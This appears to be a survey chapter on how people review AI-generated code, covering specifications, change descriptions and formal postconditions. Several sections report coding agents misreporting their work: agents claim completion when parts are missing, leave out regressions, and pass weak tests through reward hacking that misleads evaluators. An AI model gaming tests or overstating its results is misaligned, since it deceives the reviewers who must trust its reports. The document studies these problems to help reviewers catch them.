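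Agents' changes can make code more complex without anyone discussing it. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that developers accepted or rejected without discussion, and measured their effect on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. The refund function has a complexity of 4, counting one to start with, one for the loop and one for each of the two conditions. Pull requests from every agent except Copilot raised complexity more often than they lowered it, though many left it unchanged. The effect on complexity made no difference to whether developers accepted a pull request.

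However, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three models was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code. It also had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, so code that is easy to read can still be dangerous. The finding on simplicity is compatible with the earlier one on complexity, because adding simple code can still make an existing program more complex.

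### Does it help to know that an AI wrote the code?

Unlike Singh and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found an effect of disclosure. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes for each of three small Java projects and could use Copilot while they worked. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make typical errors. In one project, a zoo management program, the code for creating a lion tried to set the colour of its feathers.

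The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the others, and reported more effort. Of the 14 participants who had not been told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI wrote the code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on authorship labels as mixed. It also cites an older experiment in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. The machine was an automated repair tool from before language models.

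The two main studies may have reached different results because they set different tasks. Tang and colleagues asked people to find and repair bugs, so extra effort could lead directly to more repairs, while Singh and colleagues asked them to accept or reject one revision. The result from Tang and colleagues is also fragile, because it comes from two groups of 14 and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.042). Labelling AI-generated code takes little effort and may help reviewers, but there is stronger evidence that simpler code helps them.

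Neither study closely matches everyday review. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that research on reviewing often uses small changes from systems the participants don't know, without a real purpose or contact with the author. Reviewers who know the system might do better than these participants, but they might also read less carefully.

### Training that made wrong programs harder to detect

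*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) raised the concern that training itself could make code harder to review. Its experiment examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

For programming, Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train on, so they used test results instead. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded a small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

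| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The trained model was hardly any better at solving the problems, and the evaluators were no less careful. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the evaluator's first test, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluator tried. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests.

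These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their own evidence partial, and in a forum version of the critique they say they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

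The programming experiment used no human ratings in training, so even without the bugs it would have shown more about weak tests than about human approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for full correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The figures in the table are therefore poor evidence of how today's models affect reviewers.

### Run-time values beside the code

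Reviewers can use live programming to avoid working out everything in their heads. The editor runs the code on a chosen input and continuously displays the values of its variables next to the lines that produce them. For Cy's and Ben's charges, the display could show the following steps.

| Charge | Value of `key` | Already in `seen`? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cy, 30 November | None, because the loop skips the charge | Not checked | No refund |
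| Cy, 1 December | (Cy, 35) | No | No refund |
| Ben, 5 December | (Ben, 20) | No | No refund |
| Ben, 9 December | (Ben, 20) | Yes | Refund of 20 |

An owner who sees the last row can object to it without tracing the loop. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested such an editor with 17 people in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2024). They found it could reduce both unjustified trust and unjustified distrust in generated code, and it made checking less mentally demanding for some types of task. These results are promising but preliminary, because the study had so few participants.

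The display covers only the inputs someone chooses, so last December's charges will not appear unless the reviewer adds them.

It can also provide the check on understanding that Spinellis finds missing. Before running the code, the reviewer writes down the expected result for each charge, as students did in the study by Zi and colleagues. A wrong prediction then reveals a misreading before anyone approves the change.

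## Natural-language specifications, descriptions and explanations

Agents produce a lot of prose that may supply the purpose and reasons missing from source code. A specification or plan comes before the code, and a change description, the text that accompanies a pull request, comes after it. Many models also write a reasoning trace in between, in which they work through a task before acting. How far a reviewer can rely on any of these texts depends on who wrote it, what information the writer had and what links it to the code.

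| Text | Usual author | What the author can draw on | What ties it to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or plan | The agent, with corrections from the user | The request, the conversation and any existing code | An instruction to follow it, and any tests based on it |
| Reasoning trace | The agent, during the work | Whatever the model has in its context at that moment | The agent writes the code after it |
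| Comment | The agent, along with the code | The request and the code | Its position in the file |
| Change description | The agent, after the work | The finished change and the session | It arrives with the change |
| Final report | The agent, at the end of a session | The session, including test results | A reader can compare it with the session's log |
| Explanation on request | Any model | The code, and sometimes the session | Nothing, unless someone tests it |

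### Specifications written before the code

In spec-driven development, an agent builds a program from a written specification instead of directly from a conversation. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec are tools for this. Spec Kit divides the work into four stages: specify, plan, tasks and implement. The specification describes what the program should do, the plan describes how to build it, and the task list breaks the work into steps. All three are ordinary text files that the agent reads before it writes code.

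In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, almost all of them added since 2025. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and examined 266 active projects in detail.

Agents drafted most of the interviewees' specifications, while people supplied the intent and corrected the drafts. This lets users read the agent's interpretation in plain words before any code exists. One interviewee reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" Some also discovered from a draft what they had not yet decided.

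For the refund job, a specification corrected by the shop's owner might look like this:

> Purpose: return money to customers whom the shop charged more than once for the same order.
>
> 1. Two charges count as a double charge only if they have the same order number. Equal amounts are not enough.
> 2. The job must refund every charge after the first for an order if that later charge falls in the current month of the current year. The first charge may be older.
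> 3. The job must not refund a charge that is still pending or that it has already refunded.
> 4. If the payment provider rejects a refund, the job must record the failure and continue.
>
> Assumption: each order has exactly one order number.
>
> Needs clarification: tickets sold at the door have no order number. Should the job ignore them?
>
> Examples: Ana gets 20, Ben gets nothing and Cy gets 35.

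The first section described three ways the job can go wrong: a faulty specification, a false assumption about the world, and code that violates its specification. Cy's missing refund came from a faulty specification, which rule 2 corrects. Ben's refund came from the false assumption that equal charges belong to one order, and rule 1 no longer depends on that assumption.

But rule 1 depends on a new assumption, that the shop's website doesn't create a second order number when a customer reloads the payment page. If it does, the job will miss a real double charge. The assumption is now in writing, so whoever runs the website can correct it.

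The specification doesn't prevent the third failure, in which the code violates it. An agent could read every rule and still write `key = charge.amount`. A reviewer could compare that line with rule 1, but nothing requires them to.

Also, Rule 2 helps Cy only if somebody thinks of it. An agent that drafts a specification from the owner's one-sentence request might well write "both charges fall in this month." The owner would then have to notice the problem, though she is more likely to question that sentence than the code `charge.time.month != today.month`.

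### Prose that a machine cannot check

Lahiri objects that specifications in tools like Spec Kit "remain informal and uncheckable." No program can compare rule 2 directly with the refund function. A person or an agent, usually an agent, must first turn the rule into a test or a formal statement, and may misread it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed practitioners, nearly all of whom checked code mainly through tests that agents had written. Only some also reviewed the code by hand.

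The agent also may not follow the specification. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions an agent is asked to follow from mechanisms it cannot bypass. The workflow it studies relies almost entirely on instructions, which the paper calls "enforcement by persuasion." The one exception is that the reviewing agent has only tools for reading.

The usual reply to Lahiri is that people can read and correct prose. The owner can decide whether Ben should get his money back even if she can't judge a formal statement about sets of charges, and formal specifications also depend on that kind of judgement.

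*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) takes this reply much further, arguing that if an agent can regenerate a program from its specification at any time, the code is disposable, and reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of code.

Auditing the specification works only for behaviour that the specification settles. The refund specification doesn't cover a customer whose card has expired since the purchase. One version of the program might give that customer store credit, and the next might record a failed refund. A reviewer who audited only the specification wouldn't see either choice.

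The argument also depends on people reading specifications carefully. Most of the interviewees who used other people's tools read the specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read them in full typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together. In the 266 projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of specifications, although people may have discussed the specifications elsewhere.

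Specifications can also become outdated. In the same projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, so nobody had revised them at that location. This figure overstates the problem, because OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, archives a separate file for each change and keeps the current description elsewhere. Still, a reviewer who finds an old specification next to newer code has to check whether it still applies.

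Many small programs never get a specification. Most interviewees who explained how they decide whether to write one went by the size of the task, and they commonly wrote none for bug fixes and one-off scripts. A ten-line refund job would probably get none either, even though it pays out money. One interviewee instead based the rigor of a specification on how serious a failure would be, which suits the refund job better.

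### EPIC and the quality of specifications

A template shows where information belongs but not how much is enough. To provide criteria, Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities. Seven qualities come from an international standard for software requirements, and the other three concern how specifications, plans and tasks fit together. For each quality, the researchers collected the practices used in the highest-scoring projects. The resulting framework, EPIC, contains 40 practices and is named after four groups of qualities.

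| Group | Quality | What a specification should do |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Unambiguous | Have one clear meaning, with unresolved points marked |
| | Singular | Put one obligation in each requirement |
| | Verifiable | State how someone can check each requirement |
| Precise | Dependency control | State assumptions, prerequisites and constraints |
| | Complete | Cover everything in scope, including exceptional cases |
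| Interpretable | Conforming | Follow the project's template |
| | Consistent | Use the same terms with the same meaning throughout |
| | Comprehensible | Give readers structure and context |
| Compartmentalized | Scope discipline | Keep required behaviour apart from implementation decisions |
| | Implementation-planning information | Give technical context and tasks in supporting documents |

Many of the practices are simple. One is to state measurable limits. For example, one project required query results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices. Another is to mark undecided points, as the refund specification does for tickets sold at the door. One interviewee's team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Fifteen practitioners rated the practices, and a majority endorsed every one.

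The practices for dependencies address the assumptions a reviewer most needs to find, but three of the 15 practitioners disagreed with describing in advance what happens when a dependency fails. One of them expected the agent to ask at that point. This is risky because Huang and colleagues found that agents seldom ask for clarification, even when a task is unclear.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specification files contain implementation details, although OpenSpec and Spec Kit both advise against including them. These details may help the agent, but the owner would have to search through class names and library versions to find the rules she can judge.

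### Whether specifications lead to better programs

In the third of projects with the highest EPIC scores, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. The code in the top third was also less complex, but a code analysis tool found almost as many bugs per thousand lines there as in the bottom third (medians of 0.235 and 0.248).

These comparisons don't control for differences between projects. The top third had a median of 12.5 contributors and the bottom third had 3, and larger teams may need fewer fixes for other reasons. The researchers also identified bug fixes by commit messages that begin with words such as "fix," so the difference may partly reflect how teams label their work. Claudino and colleagues present the results as exploratory and did not ask anyone to try EPIC in a project.

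The available experiments don't isolate the effect of a prose specification either. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added steps to a Spec Kit workflow to compare each document with the existing project. Over 128 runs, this raised quality, as rated by a language model, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. But both versions of the workflow were spec-driven, so the experiment can't show whether having a specification helps.

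*CodeSpec* (2026) uses executable specifications instead of prose. On 200 programming tasks, its pass rate was 49.9% and it fully solved 28 tasks, while the next best system had a pass rate of 46.1% and fully solved 26. On a set of 100 tasks, it had the highest pass rate but fully solved only 17, while a simpler agent fully solved 24. Since the systems differ in other ways, these results are weak evidence that making specifications executable improves the code.

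Most practitioners studied by Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues believed that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from that of improvements in the models. One team that had used the method for months wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The stronger argument for prose specifications is currently that they help clarify what a user wants, though the evidence for that is people's own accounts.

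### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can record a choice as the agent makes it. In Wang and Zhang's cattrs example, the trace contained a motive that is missing from the quoted parts of the agent's later report. A trace is therefore a good place to look for rejected alternatives and for reasons that other texts omit. However, a model can settle a question without writing about it, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that determined its choice. If a trace doesn't mention double purchases, a reviewer can't conclude that the agent made no assumption about them.

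### Change descriptions and the code they describe

Reviewers often use a pull request's description to decide which code to read. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined how well such descriptions match the code in 23,247 closed pull requests from five agents. They gave each one a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

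The scope component measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The file-type component measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The task-type component measures whether the description's wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. File type has the largest weight because it provides the most concrete evidence. Two researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the team used these labels to set the threshold at 0.61, with lower scores counting as high inconsistency.

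By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were highly inconsistent. Developers accepted 28.3% of them, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The inconsistent pull requests that developers accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

The researchers classified the problems in 432 descriptions that matched their code only partly or not at all. The most common problem, in 45.4%, was that the description claimed a change that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text.

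The 1.7% figure is probably too low. In the hand-labelled sample, the score found only 54.8% of the clearly inconsistent descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not clearly inconsistent. If these rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%, but they may not hold, because the researchers chose the sample to cover different agents, tasks and score ranges.

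The formula also can't detect the kind of error that matters in the refund job. Suppose the agent describes its change as "refund duplicate payments for the same order." This description would probably score well because its length suits a ten-line function, its wording fits the task, and it mentions no missing files. But it is wrong, because the function never looks at orders.

The difference in acceptance depends heavily on one agent. GitHub Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those 234. For the other four agents together, the paper's figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for inconsistent pull requests and 82% for the rest, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 52.

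Some of these pull requests may have been unfinished, and an empty change would be rejected even if its description were accurate. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it." Poor descriptions were still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers accounted for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but observational data can't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

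### Comparisons with human descriptions

Two other studies compared agents with people, using the same collection of pull requests. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured how similar descriptions were to diffs in wording and in meaning, as represented by two language models. Agents scored slightly higher than people on all four measures. On the two measures of meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and 0.83, while people averaged 0.93 and 0.78. But the study included only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of the worst descriptions, since developers had rejected almost three quarters of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged.

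Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents did better than people on commit messages, the short notes attached to individual steps of a change, with a median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68. Agents did slightly worse on descriptions of whole pull requests, at 0.86 compared with 0.88. The pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code, so a description that repeats a mistake from those messages can still score well.

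The two studies give little reason to think that agents describe their changes much worse than people do, but their data end in July 2025, so they don't cover current agents. Similarity also doesn't show that a description is true. "Refunds the later charge" and "refunds the earlier charge" are almost identical as text, but only one is true of the refund function.

### Accurate descriptions that do not help

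A description can be accurate and still be useless to a reviewer. Suppose the agent writes that the refund function "loops over the charges, skips other months and refunds any repeated pair of customer and amount." This description would probably score well on a similarity measure because it restates the code. But a reviewer who has read the code learns nothing new from it and still has to work out what happens to Ben.

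The agent could instead write, "Adds a job that refunds customers charged twice this month." This description repeats the owner's request almost word for word, so she is likely to accept it. But it omits the key choice of how the program decides that a customer was charged twice.

A more useful description would be: "The program treats two equal charges to one customer in the same month as a double charge. A customer who buys two tickets at the same price will get one refunded." The owner can object to the second sentence at once. But to write it, the agent has to recognise that matching on amount was a choice and that its consequence is worth mentioning.

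### Why a model's own explanation is circular evidence

A reviewer who can't follow the code can ask the model to explain it. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed 14 researchers who used language models for their code, and four of them used the models' explanations to verify it. One decided to use a function because the model "gave a good paragraph about it."

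Another participant asked for a program partly to combine events that occurred close together. The model wrote a block of code commented "merge close bursts," but the code merged nothing. The participant accepted it and noticed nothing unusual until the interviewer asked. The interviewees were scientists using older models, so we can't infer from the study how often professional developers make this mistake with current ones.

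Even with better models, an agent's explanation can rest on the same interpretation as its code, so, like the agent's own tests, it isn't independent evidence. An agent that took "charged twice" to mean two equal charges may explain that the function refunds customers who were charged twice, without stating that assumption. A different model may repeat the misreading if it relies on the function's name and comments.

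An explanation is more useful when it makes claims the reviewer can check independently. If it names a library function, the reviewer can look it up in the official documentation. The reviewer can also ask for a prediction of what the program will do with two charges of 20 to Ben on 5 and 9 December, then run the program on them. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation is unreliable. Otherwise, the owner can judge whether the result is what the program should produce.

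### What agents disclose in their final reports

People who hand a task to an agent and come back later may know little about the work beyond the agent's final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a claim in a report unfaithful if the session records contradict it or fail to support it, so an unfaithful claim can still be true. They examined 435 reports from developers' sessions with agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%).

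This doesn't contradict the 1.7% for pull requests, because Gong and colleagues compared broad features of a description with the diff, while Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against the session. The sessions came from developers on public projects who had agreed to have them logged, so the share may differ in companies.

The researchers also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success. In the largest subtype, which made up 32.4% of all the claims, the agent reported work as complete or correct when a required part was missing or a problem remained.

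An agent can do real work and still report an effect it did not achieve. In one case, an agent revised the code for a contributor's pull request, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. In another, an agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.

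Admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents had to build or improve other agents. Nine of their final reports lacked support in the records, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but reviewers should probably spend most of their effort checking claims of full completion.

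Omissions are harder to count. One agent in AgentSWE recorded four regressions (cases where performance had become worse) in the version it delivered, but didn't report them. Yang and colleagues count only claims, so leaving out a requirement doesn't make a report unfaithful by their measure. "Added the refund job. Both tests pass" would be faithful, even though it tells the owner nothing about Ben. Specification satisficing makes such omissions more likely. Neither study measures what share of unfinished or altered requirements agents disclose.

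A second model can find many of the unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, each report with the session's records and asked it to look for such claims, it detected 59.7% of them. FaithDetector, a method that uses the same model but checks each claim for the kinds of error found earlier, detected 87.0%, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. Both methods need the session's records, which a pull request's reviewer may not have.

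Agents could also write reports that are easier to check. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real client and reported that it "should start normally," but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that startup in the real application still needs to be checked. For the refund job, the agent could report that both tests passed with a stand-in for the payment provider and that it has not yet tried a real refund.

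## Contracts and formal specifications

When an agent reports that two tests passed, a reviewer knows what the program does with two inputs. A machine-checkable formal specification can cover every input.

Lahiri ranks formal specifications by how much of a program's behaviour they define. Tests define the least, followed by contracts, which are statements in the program's own language about what must be true at a certain point. A postcondition is a contract that a function's result must satisfy whenever the function returns. In Python, programmers write contracts with `assert`, which stops the program with an error if the statement is false.

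Suppose the refund function also returns a list, `refunded`, of the charges it refunded, and each charge has an order number. A postcondition for the job could then be:

```python
for i, charge in enumerate(charges):
    repeat = any(c.order == charge.order for c in charges[:i])
    this_month = ((charge.time.year, charge.time.month)
                  == (today.year, today.month))
    assert (charge in refunded) == (repeat and this_month)
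```

For each charge, the first step checks for an earlier charge with the same order number. The second checks that the charge falls in the current month of the current year. The last line requires a refund if both checks pass and forbids one otherwise. The original function violates this postcondition twice, because it refunds Ben's second ticket and doesn't refund Cy.

The postcondition still leaves out the domain assumption that every charge in the list has settled, so it requires a refund for Ana even if her second charge never goes through.

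A run-time check also comes late, because the function has already sent Ben his 20 by the time it returns. The shop could avoid this by having the function only make the list, and paying the refunds after the check.

Language models can write useful postconditions. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

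### Proofs and specialised languages

Verification-aware languages such as Dafny, and Verus for Rust, allow specifications that use phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". Before the code runs, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets its specifications for all possible inputs. The proof often requires additional information, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Models now write much of this too. Lahiri describes VeriStruct, an AI-assisted system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 Verus modules for data structures such as linked lists and hash maps.

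At the far end of Lahiri's range, the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. In 3DGen, AI agents read the prose documents that define internet protocols and translate them into 3D, a small language for describing data formats. Automatically generated tests help the agents correct their drafts. A compiler then turns the 3D description into a parser (a program that reads data in that format) in C or Rust, with a proof that the parser matches the description. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats.

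3DGen has a great advantage over the refund job, which had only one sentence from the ticket shop's owner to work from. Much of a protocol's intent is already written down in a published document that people negotiated in detail.

### Measuring a specification

A specification is unsound if it rejects correct behaviour and incomplete if it accepts incorrect behaviour. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) measures both faults without needing a program, using a set of tests that each consist of an input and its correct output.

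- The specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every correct output.
- To measure completeness, a tool alters the correct outputs, for example by dropping an element from a list or inserting a random value. Completeness is the share of these altered outputs that the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

One task was to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification with two postconditions. In simplified form, they are:

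```
any value is in the result  ==>  it is in both arrays
the result has no repeated values
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the first postcondition limits which values the result may contain but doesn't require it to contain any.

For the arrays [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct result is [2,3]. GPT-4's specification accepts that result, so the specification is sound on this test. A stronger version replaces the arrow with `<==>` ("if and only if"), which also requires the result to contain every shared value. We can compare the two specifications on four wrong outputs.

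| Wrong output | One-way version (`==>`) | Two-way version (`<==>`) |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects, because 2 and 3 are missing |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects, because 3 is missing |
| [2,3,4] | Rejects, because 4 is not in both arrays | Rejects, for the same reason |
| [3,3] | Rejects, because 3 occurs twice | Rejects, because 3 occurs twice and 2 is missing |
| Completeness | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

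A program that always returns an empty list would meet the one-way version, and a verifier could prove it, but the researchers who first collected these specifications had reviewed this one by hand and labelled it strong. Lahiri gave it a completeness score of 0.6, using the benchmark's own tests. His tool handled 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its results mostly matched the human labels, but it found at least two more weak specifications that reviewers had called strong. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could return a million for a list of small numbers and still meet it.

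A high score doesn't prove that a specification is complete. If the table had only the last two wrong outputs, the one-way version would score 2 of 2. None of the four outputs tests for order, either. Both versions accept [3,2], so even the two-way version is incomplete if the user wants the result in ascending order.

The measures also depend on correct tests. For the "remove duplicates" request, GPT-4 wrote a specification that keeps one copy of each number. It failed the soundness check only because the tests were written for the other reading of the request. In three other cases, a specification failed because somebody had copied a test wrongly, for example by giving 25 as the cube of 5. A failed check therefore shows that the specification and the test conflict, and a person has to decide which to correct.

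### The argument for reviewing specifications instead of code

Lahiri expects specifications to become the main interface between people's intent and what software does. That suggests a way to handle more generated code than anyone can read:

1. A specification is shorter than the code.
2. People can judge whether it describes what they want.
3. A checker establishes that the code meets it.
4. It covers everything about the program that matters.
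5. So reviewers can read the specification and leave the code unread.

A specification is short relative to its program when the result is easy to describe but hard to compute. "The list is in ascending order and has the same elements as before" describes the result of any sorting program, however long. The refund job consists almost entirely of rules, so its postcondition is about half as long as the function, and would be longer if it also covered failed refunds and pending charges. Generated specifications can be long too. In *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote C programs for 17 tasks, along with assertions about them. The programs had 30 assertions on average, ranging from 10 for a simple sorting program to 85 for tic-tac-toe.

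The claim about checkers is the best supported, and automatic checking is the main advantage of formal specifications over prose ones. But proofs can be slow or fail. In Viverra, checking a Sudoku program took about 35 minutes and left 6 of its 49 assertions unverified.

The weakest point of a specification is that it covers only what somebody put into it. The refund postcondition, for example, would allow a function that also sent every customer an unwanted email. A formal statement can also cover less than its description suggests. In one of Viverra's examples, a sorting program has to report how many times it swapped two numbers. The model generated a plan to check that the reported total equals the number of swaps. But the assertion it linked to this plan only compares two variables immediately after the program has copied one into the other, so it would hold even if the program had counted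 the swaps wrongly.

The remaining claim is that people can judge specifications. The argument depends heavily on this claim because people who can judge specifications may notice when one is too weak.

### An experiment with 86 programmers

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this claim directly in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They paired each of 26 short Python functions from the HumanEval benchmark with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written the postconditions for an earlier study. A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right output, so correctness here corresponds to soundness.

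Each postcondition appeared either alone or with one of four kinds of comment:

- An exact comment said the same as the postcondition.
- An under-specified comment left out a condition.
- An over-specified comment added one.
- An incorrect comment did both.

Each of the 86 participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, was asked to judge ten postconditions. They saw the function with its description and could assume that the code was correct. For each postcondition, they decided whether it accurately described the function's behaviour, rated how completely it did so, and stated their confidence.

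Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. Experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models did not predict accuracy.

The widest gap was for a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists. The incorrect postcondition fails when the first list repeats a shared number. For [1,1,2] and [1,4], it requires [1,1] and rejects the right answer, [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it recognised that it was incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it. But this "correct" postcondition has the same weakness as GPT-4's Dafny specification, because it accepts an empty list even when the two input lists share elements.

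Participants had some sense of how complete a postcondition was. They tended to give higher ratings to correct postconditions that detected more bugs by an independent measure, but the correlation was weak (0.18, where 1 would be perfect).

At these rates, human review is a weak filter for mistakes. Suppose one in ten of an agent's postconditions is incorrect. If reviewers approve 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, about 7% of the postconditions they approve would still be incorrect. They would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

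Exact comments did not significantly improve judgements compared with having none, although participants spent longer on the task. Under-specified comments led to significantly worse judgements than exact ones. They also raised confidence from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25. Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with none, but Kaufman and colleagues treat that difference as anecdotal.

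### How the programmers reasoned

To find out why people missed mistakes, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. The researchers identified five strategies. The last column of the table shows them applied to the refund postcondition.

| Strategy | What the programmer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clause comparison | Matches parts of the postcondition with parts of the function or its description | The request mentions this month, and so does the postcondition |
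| Logic walk-through | Follows the postcondition step by step | Look for an earlier charge, then check the month |
| Positive example | Tries a case that passes | Ana gets one refund |
| Negative example | Tries a case that fails | Ben gets a refund for a second order |
| Intuition | Decides that it seems right or wrong | It looks like what the owner asked for |

Participants were more accurate when they could compare clauses directly, for instance when a postcondition lacked a condition that the description mentioned. Comparing clauses wouldn't reveal the missing check for settled charges, because the owner's request doesn't mention settlement either. Participants relied partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those were wrong.

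Of the 29 times that participants judged a postcondition incorrect, they used a negative example 18 times. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. This fits the response times in the main experiment, where participants took 123 seconds on average when they recognised an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

The experiment has several limits. The functions were short, the participants were in the United States, and newer models probably write fewer incorrect postconditions. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse with more complex code, but they did not test this. Participants also compared each postcondition with a function they could assume was correct. A reviewer of generated code can't make that assumption, but may know the function's purpose better than the participants did.

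### When verified comments help

Viverra's results look more encouraging. Wu and colleagues translated verified assertions into plain-language comments and asked crowdworkers who worked in IT ten multiple-choice questions about the programs. At least 20 people answered each question with the comments, and at least 20 others answered it without them. Those who saw the comments were more accurate on eight questions and equally accurate on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints the points of a network, accuracy was 100% with the comments and 40% without them.

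The two studies measured different abilities. Each question Wu and colleagues asked was about a fact that a comment stated and a tool had already checked, so participants only had to find the comment and understand it. Kaufman and colleagues asked people to work out for themselves whether a statement was right. Together, the results suggest that a machine should check whether a statement is true of the code before a person sees it. The person can then concentrate on whether the behaviour is what the owner wants, a judgement that neither study tested.

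### Misreading formal logic

The postconditions in these studies describe a single result. Specifications of systems that keep running often use linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" for describing how things change over time. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand this logic. In three rounds of the study, participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

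| Participants | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

A common mistake was to leave out "always". In this logic, a formula without it applies only to the first moment. Suppose an agent specifies a service that monitors the shop's charges with "if a charge is a duplicate, the shop eventually refunds it". A service that refunded duplicates present when it started but ignored all later ones would meet this specification. A reader could easily miss this because the English sentence sounds as if it covers all charges.

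Half of the 57 students also showed signs of misunderstanding "until". In this logic, "The charge stays flagged until the shop refunds it" guarantees that the refund will happen, but these students seemed to think it might never come.

If an agent writes the formulas, people only have to read them, which is easier than writing them. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven, and these formulas were short.

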